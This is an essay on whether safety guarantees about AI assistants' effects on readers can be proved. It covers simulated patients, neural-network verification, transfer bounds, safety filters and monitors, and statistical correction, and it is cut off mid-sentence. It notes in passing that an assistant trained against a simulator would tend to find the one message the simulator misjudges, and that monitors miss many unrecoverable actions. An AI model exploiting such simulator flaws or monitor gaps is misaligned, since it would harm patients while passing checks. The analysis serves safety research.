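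Researchers check identifiability with a recovery test. They generate artificial data from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to it, and count how often the model that generated the data fits best. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) applies the test to five models of how people learn sequences. The test almost always recovered the paper's preferred model, but one rival often fitted data from the other three models better than the model that generated it. A recovery test covers only the listed candidates and the kinds of stimuli in the experiment. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues suggest also requiring programs to predict brain recordings, which could distinguish programs that predict the same choices.

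The problem is worse for texts because their features tend to occur together. Suppose that in a study of patient messages, the longer lists of side effects also contain the more serious ones. A program in which alarm grows with the number of side effects and one in which it depends only on the worst of them could fit the data equally well. Their predictions would differ for a message that lists eight trivial side effects, which an assistant could easily write. Experimenters can separate these two features by varying them independently, but an assistant's messages can combine far more features than any study can test.

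A verifier could use a set-valued model containing the predictions of every program that fits the data instead of choosing one program, although each extra program can raise the worst case. This still doesn't make the guarantee sound, because the search may have missed the program that describes the patient. Kasenberg and colleagues say that nothing guarantees their discoveries match the brain's true mechanisms, and they treat them as hypotheses for scientists to test.

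## What can be proved about a reader model that is a neural network?

The developer of a neural network can read every weight and compute the output for any input, so the network's behavior is as well defined as an ACT-R model's. The network is opaque because the developer has no short argument that its output will stay within limits on inputs nobody has tried. A proof could supply that argument for the simulator, but it would not establish whether the result also holds for real readers.

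### One text and every text

Suppose a simulator reads one message and a description of the patient, then gives a probability for each action on a fixed list. Running it once proves what it predicts for that patient and message, apart from rounding errors. If the simulated patient replies in free text, even a single message is hard to analyze. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents a language model's possible outputs as a tree in which each branch adds one token, a word or part of a word. As with whole conversations, adding up the probabilities of all the harmful paths would give the exact risk, but with a vocabulary of V tokens there are V to the power L possible replies of L tokens.

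With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an assistant could likewise send 10⁵⁰ different messages of ten tokens, or 10¹²⁵⁰ of 250 tokens (about 200 words). Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that treats the simulator as a black box must, in the worst case, try a number of inputs proportional to the number of possible messages. The risk could jump for any message the verifier skips. The verifier also cannot assume that similar messages have similar effects, since adding "don't" to "stop taking the tablets" reverses the advice.

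A gatekeeper that checks each message just before the assistant sends it needs only the first kind of claim. It could keep the total simulated risk for twenty messages below 1 in 1,000 by blocking any message with a simulated risk of 1 in 20,000 or more. The claim would still have to cover every state the patient might be in. A developer who wants a certificate before deployment needs the claim about every text.

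### Bound propagation

Neural-network verifiers avoid trying inputs one by one. They start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value. Take a toy network that turns x, a number from 0 to 1 for how alarming a message is, into a risk score:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

The score rises with x until both equal 0.5, then stays level. Simple interval arithmetic bounds the first term between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so it bounds the score between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are sound but loose, because no single x makes the first term 1 and the second term 0. Linear bound propagation preserves the dependence on x by bounding each term between two straight lines. The second term is never below x − 0.5 and, in this range, never above 0.5x. The score is therefore at least x − 0.5x, which is never negative, and at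 most x − (x − 0.5), which is 0.5. These bounds match the score's exact range, 0 to 0.5.

In a large network, the gaps left by the lines add up over the layers. Verifiers then split the problem into cases, such as x below 0.5 and x above it, and bound each case separately. Each unit they split can double the number of cases.

An annual competition tests these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Most problems concerned local robustness, meaning that small changes to one input, such as an image, don't change the network's answer. Some of the problems for the largest network allowed changes to only one pixel.

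The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, used two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers had reduced the number of layers because transformers are hard to verify. Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, is about 500 times the size of the largest network in the competition and nearly a million times the size of these two classifiers. CORE, with about 450,000 parameters, is well within the competition's size range. But because it takes in a transcript one speech sound at a time, a verifier would have to pass the bounds through its memories at every step, and they could widen each time.

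One benchmark, safeNLP, uses text, including a collection of medical queries. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers reword the sentence in several ways and draw the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the versions. The verifier must prove that a network with about 4,000 parameters assigns every point in the box to the same class. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

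Local robustness is also the wrong property for much of what a reader model must do. An image classifier should ignore a slightly altered pixel, but a simulated patient's response should change when "don't" is added to the text. Training a network to be easier to verify generally makes it less sensitive to small changes, which can reduce its accuracy. In the competition's hardest image benchmark, networks trained to withstand small changes to every pixel classified about 84% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 57% for networks trained to withstand changes four times as large.

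Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require every verifier to produce a proof that another program can check.

### Proofs from a network's internals

A verifier with an explanation of how a network works can skip checking most of the inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so they could run each network on all of them and compare the results with those of shorter proofs.

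The weights show that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so one proof checked only sequences with at most three different numbers and assumed the worst-case order. Shorter proofs relied more on this explanation of how the networks work.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
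|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely more on how attention works | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation is incomplete. The weights also contain small irregularities that Gross and colleagues couldn't explain. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof must assume that they combine in the most damaging way. One short proof that handled the irregularities in a single component more crudely guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy. The problem grows with the number of components, and these networks had only one layer and one attention head.

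Accuracy here is also an average over all inputs. A guarantee of 95% does not identify the inputs in the other 5%, and an assistant might send mostly those. The correct answer to the task of finding the largest number can be defined in one line. To prove anything similar about a simulated patient, someone would first have to state what the network computes when it turns a message about muscle pain into a decision.

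Later work has extended the method to other parts of small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof about a layer that earlier studies of networks trained on clock arithmetic had left unexplained. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks that perform a more general kind of arithmetic and proves bounds close to the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for a circuit, a small part of a network that largely determines its output. They run the circuit and the full network side by side in α,β-CROWN, which proves that the two outputs stay close throughout a region of inputs. Their experiments use standard image networks.

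Two papers from September 2026 apply such methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify what individual attention heads do in models as large as GPT-2, over regions spanned by a few paraphrases. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the substitute networks that researchers train to translate a layer's activity into features with readable labels, such as a feature for pathogens. They examined whether the features persist when someone rewords the sentence. For each word, they used the whole region between the vectors of its synonyms, which covers every combination of synonyms without listing them.

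Ladner and Althoff could not propagate that region through all of GPT-2, a small model by current standards. They instead built a new region at each layer from paraphrases they had run, so each certificate applies to a single layer. Retraining a substitute network to make it easier to verify cut its certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived rewording. This is probably due partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym. A simulated patient built on a model like this could give a different answer about a medicine for reasons unrelated to patients, and any sound bound on its behavior would have to allow for that.

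### Sampling the simulator

Statistical model checking works for a network of any size because it only requires running it. For the worried patient, each run is a whole conversation, in which the program draws a starting state, the assistant and the simulated patient exchange twenty messages, and the program records whether the patient wrongly stops the medicine. The share of runs that end this way estimates the probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent runs, n, that puts the estimate within t of the simulator's true probability, with a chance of error of at most δ:

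n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, n is about 18,400. The size of the network and the number of possible messages don't appear in the formula.

An error of 0.01 is ten times the limit in the medicine example, and reducing it to 0.0005 would take about 7.4 million runs. Far fewer runs can be enough when the event is rare. Nazeri and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals to calculate directly which probabilities are compatible with the observed count. If the simulated patient never stops in n runs, the upper limit on the probability of stopping, with 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). This upper limit falls below 0.001 after about 3,700 runs without a stop, a number that a developer can easily carry out.

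The result certifies a probability for one assistant, one simulator and one way of drawing the starting states. The 95% means that the method gives a wrong interval at most one time in 20. The certified probability is an average over starting states, so it doesn't limit the risk for each patient. If one starting state in 10,000 makes the simulated patient certain to stop and the others carry no risk, the average risk is 1 in 10,000. The assistant will probably pass, even though it fails every patient in that state. Changing the assistant or the prompt that describes the patient requires new runs, and a claim about every text would require runs for every text.

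Sampling is also an inefficient way to study very rare events. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' examples, sampling a language model at temperature 0.7 produced no harmful answers to a prompt, so the lower bound on its risk was zero. They therefore steered the search toward harmful branches of the tree and added up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the harmful outputs they found. This sum can't exceed the true risk, however poor the steering is. With a simulated patient, this method could prove that an assistant fails by finding conversations that end in a wrongful stop and have a total probability above 0.001. Proving this way that an assistant passes would require finding harmless conversations that account for at least 99.9% of the probability. Each conversation is so unlikely that there would be far too many to find.

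Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10 and require at least Level 8 for a strong guarantee. Level 8 requires a finite amount of testing with a known limit on what the tests have missed. Sampling nearly meets this standard for the average risk. It does not reach Level 9, which requires a sound bound, because an unlucky sample can make the reported limit lower than the true average risk.

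### Checking a simpler model instead

Another option is to replace the network with a model that existing tools can analyze. Agarwal and colleagues propose a weighted automaton, which has finitely many states and a number on each transition between them. To score a text, it multiplies the numbers along each path the text can take through the states, then adds the products. Algorithms can compare such automata and check their properties for texts of every length at once.

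To build the automaton, Agarwal and colleagues rewrite a one-layer transformer as a network that reads one token at a time. They then fill a table with its output for every pairing of a short beginning with a short ending, and compress the table into a few states. With a vocabulary of 100,000, even beginnings of two tokens need about ten billion rows, so the explosion in size returns while the automaton is being built. A proof about the automaton applies to the network only if someone has bounded the difference between them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* notes that current estimates of such errors are conservative and often assume that the data never change.

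In *"Do You Understand How I Feel?"*, a January 2026 study of therapy chatbots, Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues avoided both problems by fitting a small model directly to records of conversations. The model, a stochastic hybrid automaton, has one part for the therapist and one for the patient. Each state is a phase of the session. In each phase, a speaker chooses a type of statement, such as asking or informing, with the frequency found in a collection of counseling dialogues. The choice affects which phase comes next. Meanwhile, an equation changes the patient's valence, a number for how pleasant or unpleasant their feelings are. A language model trained on other recordings had estimated valence from the dialogues.

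Dettori and colleagues then used UPPAAL, a statistical model checker, to test three requirements for empathy under three strategies for the therapist. The therapist either chose statements at random, followed the frequencies in the data, or always chose the type of statement that most improved the patient's valence. The table gives the estimated range for the probability of meeting each requirement.

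| Requirement | Best for valence | Random | Frequencies in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The therapist reaches sympathetic reasoning | 74–84% | 67–77% | 67–77% |
| The session ends with the patient in a positive state | 20–29% | 17–26% | 10–19% |
| The patient reaches a positive state after a minimum time | 94–100% | 86–95% | 91–99% |

Dettori and colleagues conclude that the valence strategy did best on every requirement, but they call the results preliminary. Most of the ranges overlap, and the strategy is clearly ahead only of the data's frequencies, and only on the second requirement. More simulated sessions would narrow the ranges. Dettori and colleagues also report that the automaton reproduced the main patterns in dialogues held out for testing.

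The study shows that a formal check of a fitted reader model is already practical, but the automaton doesn't represent the wording of messages. "Some people on this drug report muscle pain" and "This drug can destroy your muscles" might both count as informing, in which case the automaton would treat them identically. The check therefore applies to a plan for the conversation and doesn't limit which sentences the chatbot's language model writes to carry it out.

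### What AI theorem provers change

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues called the specialist labor of writing proofs a very high burden, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. By late 2026 this hope looked justified. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. AI also helps to build verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months, and it was the runner-up in the 2026 competition.

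A claim such as "this simulator never gives a message a risk above 1 in 20,000" is as precise as VP ≠ VNP, because the weights define the simulator completely, so a strong prover could start work on it today. But the claim may well be false, since among 10¹²⁵⁰ messages some meaningless string probably makes a large network exceed the limit. To exclude such strings, the developer would need a formal definition of a meaningful message. Even if the claim is true, it may have no short proof, because training rewards accurate predictions whether or not the weights have a simple explanation. The irregularities in Gross and colleagues' tiny networks illustrate this.

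AI may find explanations that people have missed, which could shorten some proofs. Knowing what counts as an explanation would help, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers who study networks' internal mechanisms don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

Better provers help even less with developing a theory of readers. A prover derives consequences from premises, and premises about how frightened people respond to a warning have to come from observing frightened people. If a modeler assumes that patients who trust the assistant always follow its advice, a prover can derive many conclusions about the worried patient that are correct given that assumption. An AI system could suggest a better assumption, but someone would still have to test it on patients.

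## When does a proof about simulated readers hold for real ones?

A proof about simulated patients applies to real patients only to the extent that the two respond alike. How alike they must be depends on the model gap ε and the number of messages. The exact relation follows from a short argument.

### The transfer bound

If the simulator's distribution over next states and actions is within ε of the real one for every reader state and every text, we can draw one response from each distribution so that the two are identical with probability at least 1 − ε. Mathematicians call this joint draw a coupling. For example, suppose a simulated patient takes tonight's tablet with probability 0.90 and a real one with probability 0.89, and each otherwise skips it. We draw one random number between 0 and 1 for both patients. Both take the tablet if the number is below 0.89, and both skip it if the number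 is above 0.90. They differ only when it falls in between, which happens 1% of the time.

Now run a simulated and a real conversation side by side, starting from the same state. As long as the two patients have matched so far, the assistant has seen the same replies, so it can send both the same next message. Each message keeps the match with probability at least 1 − ε, and after n messages the patients still match with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the real patient comes to harm, either the simulated patient did too or the match broke at some point. Therefore

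real harm ≤ proved harm + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a general version for Markov chains, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the current state. The result covers any property of a fixed number of steps, such as "the patient never wrongly stops within twenty messages". It extends to processes that a controller steers, as the assistant does here, if the two models stay close under every choice the controller could make. The bound is tight, because if simulated patients never stop and real ones stop with probability ε after each message, the extra harm over n messages is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

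The table shows what a proved bound of 0.001 over twenty messages guarantees about real patients.

| Model gap ε per message | Guaranteed limit on real harm |
|---|---|
| 0.033 | 0.490 |
| 0.01 | 0.183 |
| 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 0.00005 | 0.002 |

The first row is based on Claude Opus 5.5's average distance from real answers on new survey questions, with the generous assumption that the same distance holds for every message. Even the last row exceeds the specification's total limit of 0.001. To meet that limit, a developer could prove a bound of 0.0005 for the simulator, but would then need a gap of at most 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000.

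Another theorem by Bian and Abate shows how strict this is. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a judge sees a real conversation or a simulated one. If d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes give to any set of conversations, the best possible judge guesses correctly with probability ½ + d/2. If d is at most 0.0005, no judge, human or machine, can be right more than 50.025% of the time. A program that is right 55% of the time proves that d is at least 0.10. It doesn't prove that the simulator is wrong about harm, since the program may be detecting only that real patients make more typing errors. A program that fails to tell the conversations apart proves little, because a better one might succeed.

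The gap must also include differences in the reader's next state, which nobody can see. Suppose the first message alarms real patients but leaves simulated ones calm, and both take that night's tablet. After the second message, only alarmed patients stop taking the tablets, and the simulator gets this rule right. It then predicts visible actions perfectly from every state, yet every real patient stops and no simulated patient does. A modeler can avoid this problem by defining the state as the visible record of the conversation plus whatever the assistant knows about the patient, which is also the information a prompted language model receives. The guarantee then applies to a patient drawn at random from everyone with the same record, and some of those patients may face a much higher risk than average.

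When harm is rare, the absolute gap between real and simulated probabilities must be very small for the proof to be useful. If instead the real probability of every set of responses were at most 1.01 times the simulated one, twenty messages would multiply the proved bound on harm by at most 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22, so a bound of 0.001 would become about 0.00122. But a developer would then have to measure the probabilities of very rare responses to within 1%, which is also hard.

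### Why a good average fit is not enough

Researchers usually score simulators by negative log-likelihood. The expected score has two parts. One is the randomness in people's responses, which no model can remove. The other is a penalty, D, for giving the wrong probabilities, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pinsker's inequality converts the penalty for a given state and text into a limit on the gap:

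ε ≤ √(D/2)

If 0.01 of Centaur's score of 0.44 were a penalty for wrong probabilities, and that penalty were the same everywhere, the gap could be as large as 0.071. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.00005 this way would require a penalty of at most 0.000000005. Nobody knows how much of the 0.44 is penalty, because nobody knows how random the participants' choices were.

The inequality is also loose for rare events. In the earlier example, where one patient in 1,000 stops and the model predicts one in 10,000, the penalty of about 0.0014 allows a gap of up to 0.026, but the true gap is 0.0009.

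A more serious problem is that published scores are averages, while the transfer bound needs a limit on the gap for every message. Suppose a simulator is perfect on 9,999 of 10,000 messages and has a gap of 0.5 on the other one. Its average gap is 0.00005, the figure in the last row of the table, but an assistant that sends that one message to everyone could harm half its patients. An assistant trained to score well on the simulator would tend to find that message.

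An average penalty can be enough if the developer measures it in real conversations between this assistant and these patients. Penalties add up along a conversation, so if the average is D per message, the real and simulated probabilities of harm in a conversation of n messages differ by at most √(nD/2). To guarantee a difference of at most 0.001 over twenty messages, D must be at most 0.0000001. This bound does not apply to other texts, and a new version of the assistant would need a new measurement.

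### Proving safety for a set of readers

The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI by Dalrymple and colleagues permits set-valued models, so a verifier can use one instead of proving a result for a single simulator and correcting it afterward. If the set consists of all distributions within ε of the simulator's, the worst case over the set is never higher than the transfer bound. It can be lower, because the modeler can use a narrow set for a message about pharmacy opening hours and a wide set for one about muscle damage.

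In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) developed a version of this idea for machines such as cars. Their program begins with several models of its surroundings, each with a proof that certain actions are safe if that model is right. It discards a model when an observation contradicts it, and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models. They proved that the program never leaves the safe states if one of the original models is accurate. In a simulation of cruise control with an unknown error in the acceleration, the program had no collisions during 1,000 training runs, while an earlier method had 204.

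Discarding models works less well with patients. A car that moves farther than a model allows refutes that model at once, but a patient taking tonight's tablet is consistent both with a model in which the message carries a risk of 1 in 500 and with one in which the risk is 1 in 25,000. Ruling out the first at 95% confidence would take about 1,500 patients who all kept taking their tablets after reading the message. Fulton and Platzer's program can also favor actions whose results will eliminate models, but sending messages to find out which patients frighten easily would be an experiment on those patients. Their method also requires that at every step at least one action is safe under all the remaining models. For a worried patient there may be none, since silence can also do harm.

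### A game against the worst-case reader

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies the same worst-case reasoning to conversation. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends putting the food in a bowl, the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave, so the safe reply specifies a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

Bajcsy and Fisac treat the conversation as a game between the AI and an imaginary opponent who controls the person's behavior. The AI has an internal state z, such as a numerical summary of the conversation. For each z, a *predicted action bound* lists the actions the person might take. Designers can include every conceivable action or leave some out, such as knowingly doing something harmful. They suggest using a language model to generate varied responses when building the list.

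A safety margin measures the distance from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The *safety value function* V(z) is the smallest margin the conversation ever reaches if the AI plays as well as possible and the opponent chooses the worst allowed actions. If V(z) is zero or more, the AI can avoid failure forever.

Suppose a patient's alarm is measured from 0 to 10, and the patient might stop taking the medicine at 8 or above. The margin is 7 minus the alarm level. A message about a side effect raises alarm by up to 3 points. The assistant can always respond by connecting the patient to a pharmacist, but alarm may first rise by one more point while the patient searches the internet. At level 4, the message can raise alarm to 7, and the search can then raise it to 8, where the patient might stop the medicine. The value after the message is −1, so the assistant should not send it.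 At level 3, alarm can reach at most 7, so the assistant may send the message.

A *safety filter* puts this into practice with three parts. A fallback policy aims only at safety, like the transfer to the pharmacist. A monitor predicts whether the fallback would still work after the assistant's proposed message, and an intervention rule replaces the message if the monitor predicts it would not. Under Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, the filtered conversation never enters the failure set, for any assistant, if the fallback is safe at the start and every action the person takes lies within the predicted bound.

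In the medicine example, the proof depends mostly on that condition, because the harm is itself something the person does. No message is safe if the bound always includes wrongful stopping, and leaving it out entirely assumes what the developer wanted to prove. The theorem is useful when the bound includes wrongful stopping only in some situations, which requires knowing when a patient might stop, such as the threshold of 8 in the example. The theorem also defines failure by the AI's own assessment, so a patient who stops without telling anyone may never count as a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, because the uncertainty of learned models is so hard to bound clearly.

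*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called ReGuard, a small language model trained on the outcomes of simulated tasks. When ReGuard used written descriptions to steer a simulated car around obstacles, it reached the goal safely 77% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85% for a filter with direct access to the simulated world. In a shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within a $50 budget, while the model ReGuard was built on kept five.

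A third experiment is closer to the case of readers, because ReGuard could influence a simulated driver only by writing advice. The driver, played by Llama 3.1 8B, reached the goal safely 45% of the time alone and 64% with ReGuard's advice. A version of the driver that followed advice only if it seemed urgent improved from 26% to 42%. For this driver, ReGuard stressed the danger of the obstacle and put its recommended action in capital letters. Pandya and colleagues had supplied the correct steering action in the prompt, so the test measured only persuasion, and the same advice may not persuade a person.

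The filter also did not meet the theorem's conditions. In the first driving task, its monitor detected only 56% of the actions from which its fallback could not recover. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs simulators that report outcomes reliably. Researchers still lack such a simulator for human readers.

### Shielded planning with candidate users

In September 2026, researchers applied a similar method to emotional dependence on chatbots. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, divide a person's relationship with a chatbot into five stages:

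1. The person uses the chatbot as a tool.
2. The person attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
3. The person adapts their behavior to its apparent social role.
4. Emotional attachment extends into daily life.
5. The chatbot displaces human relationships, which counts as harm.

The system estimates the probability of each stage from cues in the person's messages, such as signs of vulnerability, because it never observes the stage directly. It then chooses among five types of reply, from reinforcing companionship to redirecting the person toward other people, and a language model writes the reply.

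The system has three candidate user models for each person, which specify how likely each type of reply is to move the person up or down a stage. A plan of future replies is admissible if, under all three models, the probability of reaching the harmful stage within eight turns is at most a tolerance δ. The system may choose a reply only if at least one admissible plan begins with it. Among the permitted replies, it favors the one that leaves open the most continuations that are safe and useful.

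There are 78,125 possible plans of seven replies, so checking every one would be slow. Picano and Niyato avoid this by assuming that a person at a higher stage is at least as likely as someone at a lower stage to reach any given stage next, and that one type of reply is the most protective for everyone at every stage. The program can then check a partial plan by filling the rest with that reply. The second assumption may not hold for real people, since someone strongly attached to a chatbot might feel rejected by advice to see friends and become more isolated.

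With the tolerance δ at 0.05 and plans of seven replies, 0.17% of simulated users reached the harmful stage within 30 turns, compared with 0.50% under a simpler filter that looked only one turn ahead. When the researchers made protective replies less effective, the figures were 0.17% and 9.00%, so planning helped most when harm was hard to reverse. The tolerance doesn't limit harm over the full 30 turns, because the system checks only the next eight turns each time. With plans of two replies, the system found no admissible reply on about 5% of turns.

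These results hold for users who behave as the models assume. The main assumptions came from several places:

| Assumption | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| How much a reinforcing reply raises the chance of moving up a stage, compared with a neutral one | 7.4 times | A study of real conversations in which chatbots often flattered or agreed with users |
| Chance of moving back a stage after a neutral reply | 1/8 | An estimate, from a study of delusions, that a state lasts about eight turns |
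| Chance of moving up a stage after a neutral reply | 0.06 | Set by Picano and Niyato, who found no published figure |
| Link between stages and cues | Fitted curves | 1,500 messages written by a language model |

Both studies of real conversations concerned delusions, so their figures may not apply to emotional dependence. Picano and Niyato also tested cue detection on 177 real messages, but the answers they counted as correct came from language models.

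The candidate models vary the parameters by up to 25%, so the chance of 0.06 ranges from 0.045 to 0.075. If the true figure were 0.12, the nearest candidate would be wrong by at least 0.045 per neutral turn. The transfer bound would then allow up to 0.31 of additional harm over eight such turns, about six times the tolerance. Picano and Niyato say they still need long-term data from people to establish how well their models represent real users.

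### What conformal prediction could add

Conformal prediction would let developers set the width of such a set from data instead of choosing a figure like 25%. The developer collects n real responses to messages and scores each by how unlikely it was under the simulator. For a new message, the prediction set contains every response whose score is no higher than the k-th smallest of the n scores. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning every ordering of the cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 possible ranks. The set therefore contains the person's real response with probability at least k/(n + 1), however bad the simulator is.

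For the worried patient, the method is useful only when the prediction set excludes wrongly stopping, because otherwise a verifier must assume that the patient stops. If the set does exclude it, the risk that the patient wrongly stops is at most the chance that the real response falls outside the set. Dividing a total risk of 0.001 equally among twenty messages allows 0.00005 per message, which requires at least 19,999 real responses. With fewer, the set must include every possible response.

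The guarantee is also an average over all messages. If the assistant sends only messages whose sets exclude stopping, and half of its drafts qualify, the risk among the messages it sends can be twice as high. Exchangeability fails in other ways. Later messages in a conversation depend on earlier replies, so the developer would have to treat whole conversations as single cases. Updating the assistant changes the messages, and readers may change as they get used to AI. Bajcsy and Fisac mention adaptive versions of the method that correct the set after errors, but here an error can mean that a patient has already stopped.

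Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, apply related mathematics to the gap between simulated and real answers. For each survey question, they calculate the largest gap consistent with the limited human sample. They then sort these gaps to estimate the share of new questions whose gap would stay below any given level. This estimate is more informative than an average error, which they warn can hide rare but serious failures. They demonstrate the method on four language models and the World Values Survey.

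The number of test questions limits the share of new questions the guarantee can cover. At 95% confidence, their formula can cover at most about 93% of new questions after 10,000 test questions, and about 99.2% after a million. Even at 99.2%, a conversation of twenty messages would have up to about a 15% chance of including at least one message whose gap has no proven limit. The guarantee also requires new questions to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the test questions, whereas an assistant chooses each message in response to the patient.

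### Do the framework's defenders have an answer?

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They first reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. They illustrate this with the formula derived above. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

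The arithmetic in this reply is correct. A developer who honestly reports a gap of 0.01 gets a limit of 0.183, which is true but far too weak to justify approving the assistant. But the developer must still know ε, and there is no established way to find it for readers. Picano and Niyato included uncertainty, but their result is still only as reliable as the range of 25%.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow for influence over readers, because a manipulator can succeed by persuading 30% of readers with one well-chosen message, and needs to understand only that message and those readers. A safety proof must hold for every message the assistant might send, even when the reader is the one patient in 500 who reacts unusually.

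Their broadest reply is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real benefit, because anyone who reads Picano and Niyato's list of parameters can find the 0.06 and challenge it. A filter that blocks "harmful" replies depends on similar but unstated beliefs about users.

Testing on real patients needs fewer assumptions, however. If a developer tested the finished assistant on about 3,000 real patients and none wrongly stopped, the risk would be below 0.001 with 95% confidence, assuming only that future patients and conversations resemble those in the trial. The developer could make a similar calculation by sampling a simulator, but would have to add the gap between the simulator and real patients. A simulator is worth its extra assumptions when the assistant changes too often for repeated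 trials, or when a trial would expose patients to the harm in question. In both cases, the developer has to trust the simulator on messages that no real patient has read.

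## What does adding simulated participants to human ones achieve?

A developer who puts the same questions to real patients and to a simulator can measure the simulator's average error and correct for it. The best-known method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), gives a valid estimate of people's average response even when the simulator is poor. But a poor simulator adds little to that estimate, and even a good one doesn't provide everything a safety proof requires.

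### How the correction works

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a scientist who has a few expensive measurements and a great many cheap predictions. Suppose a developer wants to know how worried patients are, on average, after reading a message about muscle pain. The developer asks 1,000 real patients to read it and rate their worry from 0 to 10. A simulator predicts the rating of each of these patients, and also of 100,000 others from the same population who never see the message. The calculation has three steps:

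1. Average the simulated ratings of the 100,000 other patients. Say the result is 4.2.
2. Measure the simulator's average error on the 1,000 real patients. If their real ratings average 5.0 and their simulated ratings average 4.1, the simulator is 0.9 too low.
3. Add the two numbers, which gives 5.1.

The result is slightly above the real patients' average of 5.0 because the simulator predicts that these 1,000 people worry a little less than the population does, and the method adjusts for that.

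In symbols, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

where Yᵢ is the rating of real patient i, f(Xᵢ) is the simulator's prediction for that patient, and f(X̃ⱼ) is its prediction for one of the N other patients. Both groups come from the same population, so the simulator's predictions have the same expected average in each. The two averages cancel, leaving the average human rating. A simulator that rated everyone three points lower would reduce the first sum by 3 and increase the second by 3.

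The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. The developer calculates both variances from the data, so a simulator that makes erratic errors produces a wide interval, not a wrong one.

This argument requires the two groups to represent the same population and the simulator to be independent of the 1,000 answers. If the developer had fine-tuned the simulator on those answers, its errors on these patients would be unusually small, and so would the correction. The factor of 1.96 is an approximation for large samples, but Angelopoulos and colleagues provide other intervals that don't rely on this approximation. The basic formula, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator, is much older than language models.

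### Giving a weak simulator less weight

A valid interval can be wider than one based on the human ratings alone. With unlimited simulated ratings, the first term of the variance disappears, leaving Var(Y − f)/n. Let σ² be the variance of the human ratings and r the correlation between simulated and human ratings. If the simulated ratings vary as much as the human ones, Var(Y − f) equals 2(1 − r)σ². When r is 0.20, this is 1.6σ², so the interval from 1,000 patients is as wide as one from 625 patients without simulated ratings. Under these assumptions, adding simulated ratings narrows the interval only if r is above 0.5.

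Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by adding a weight, λ:

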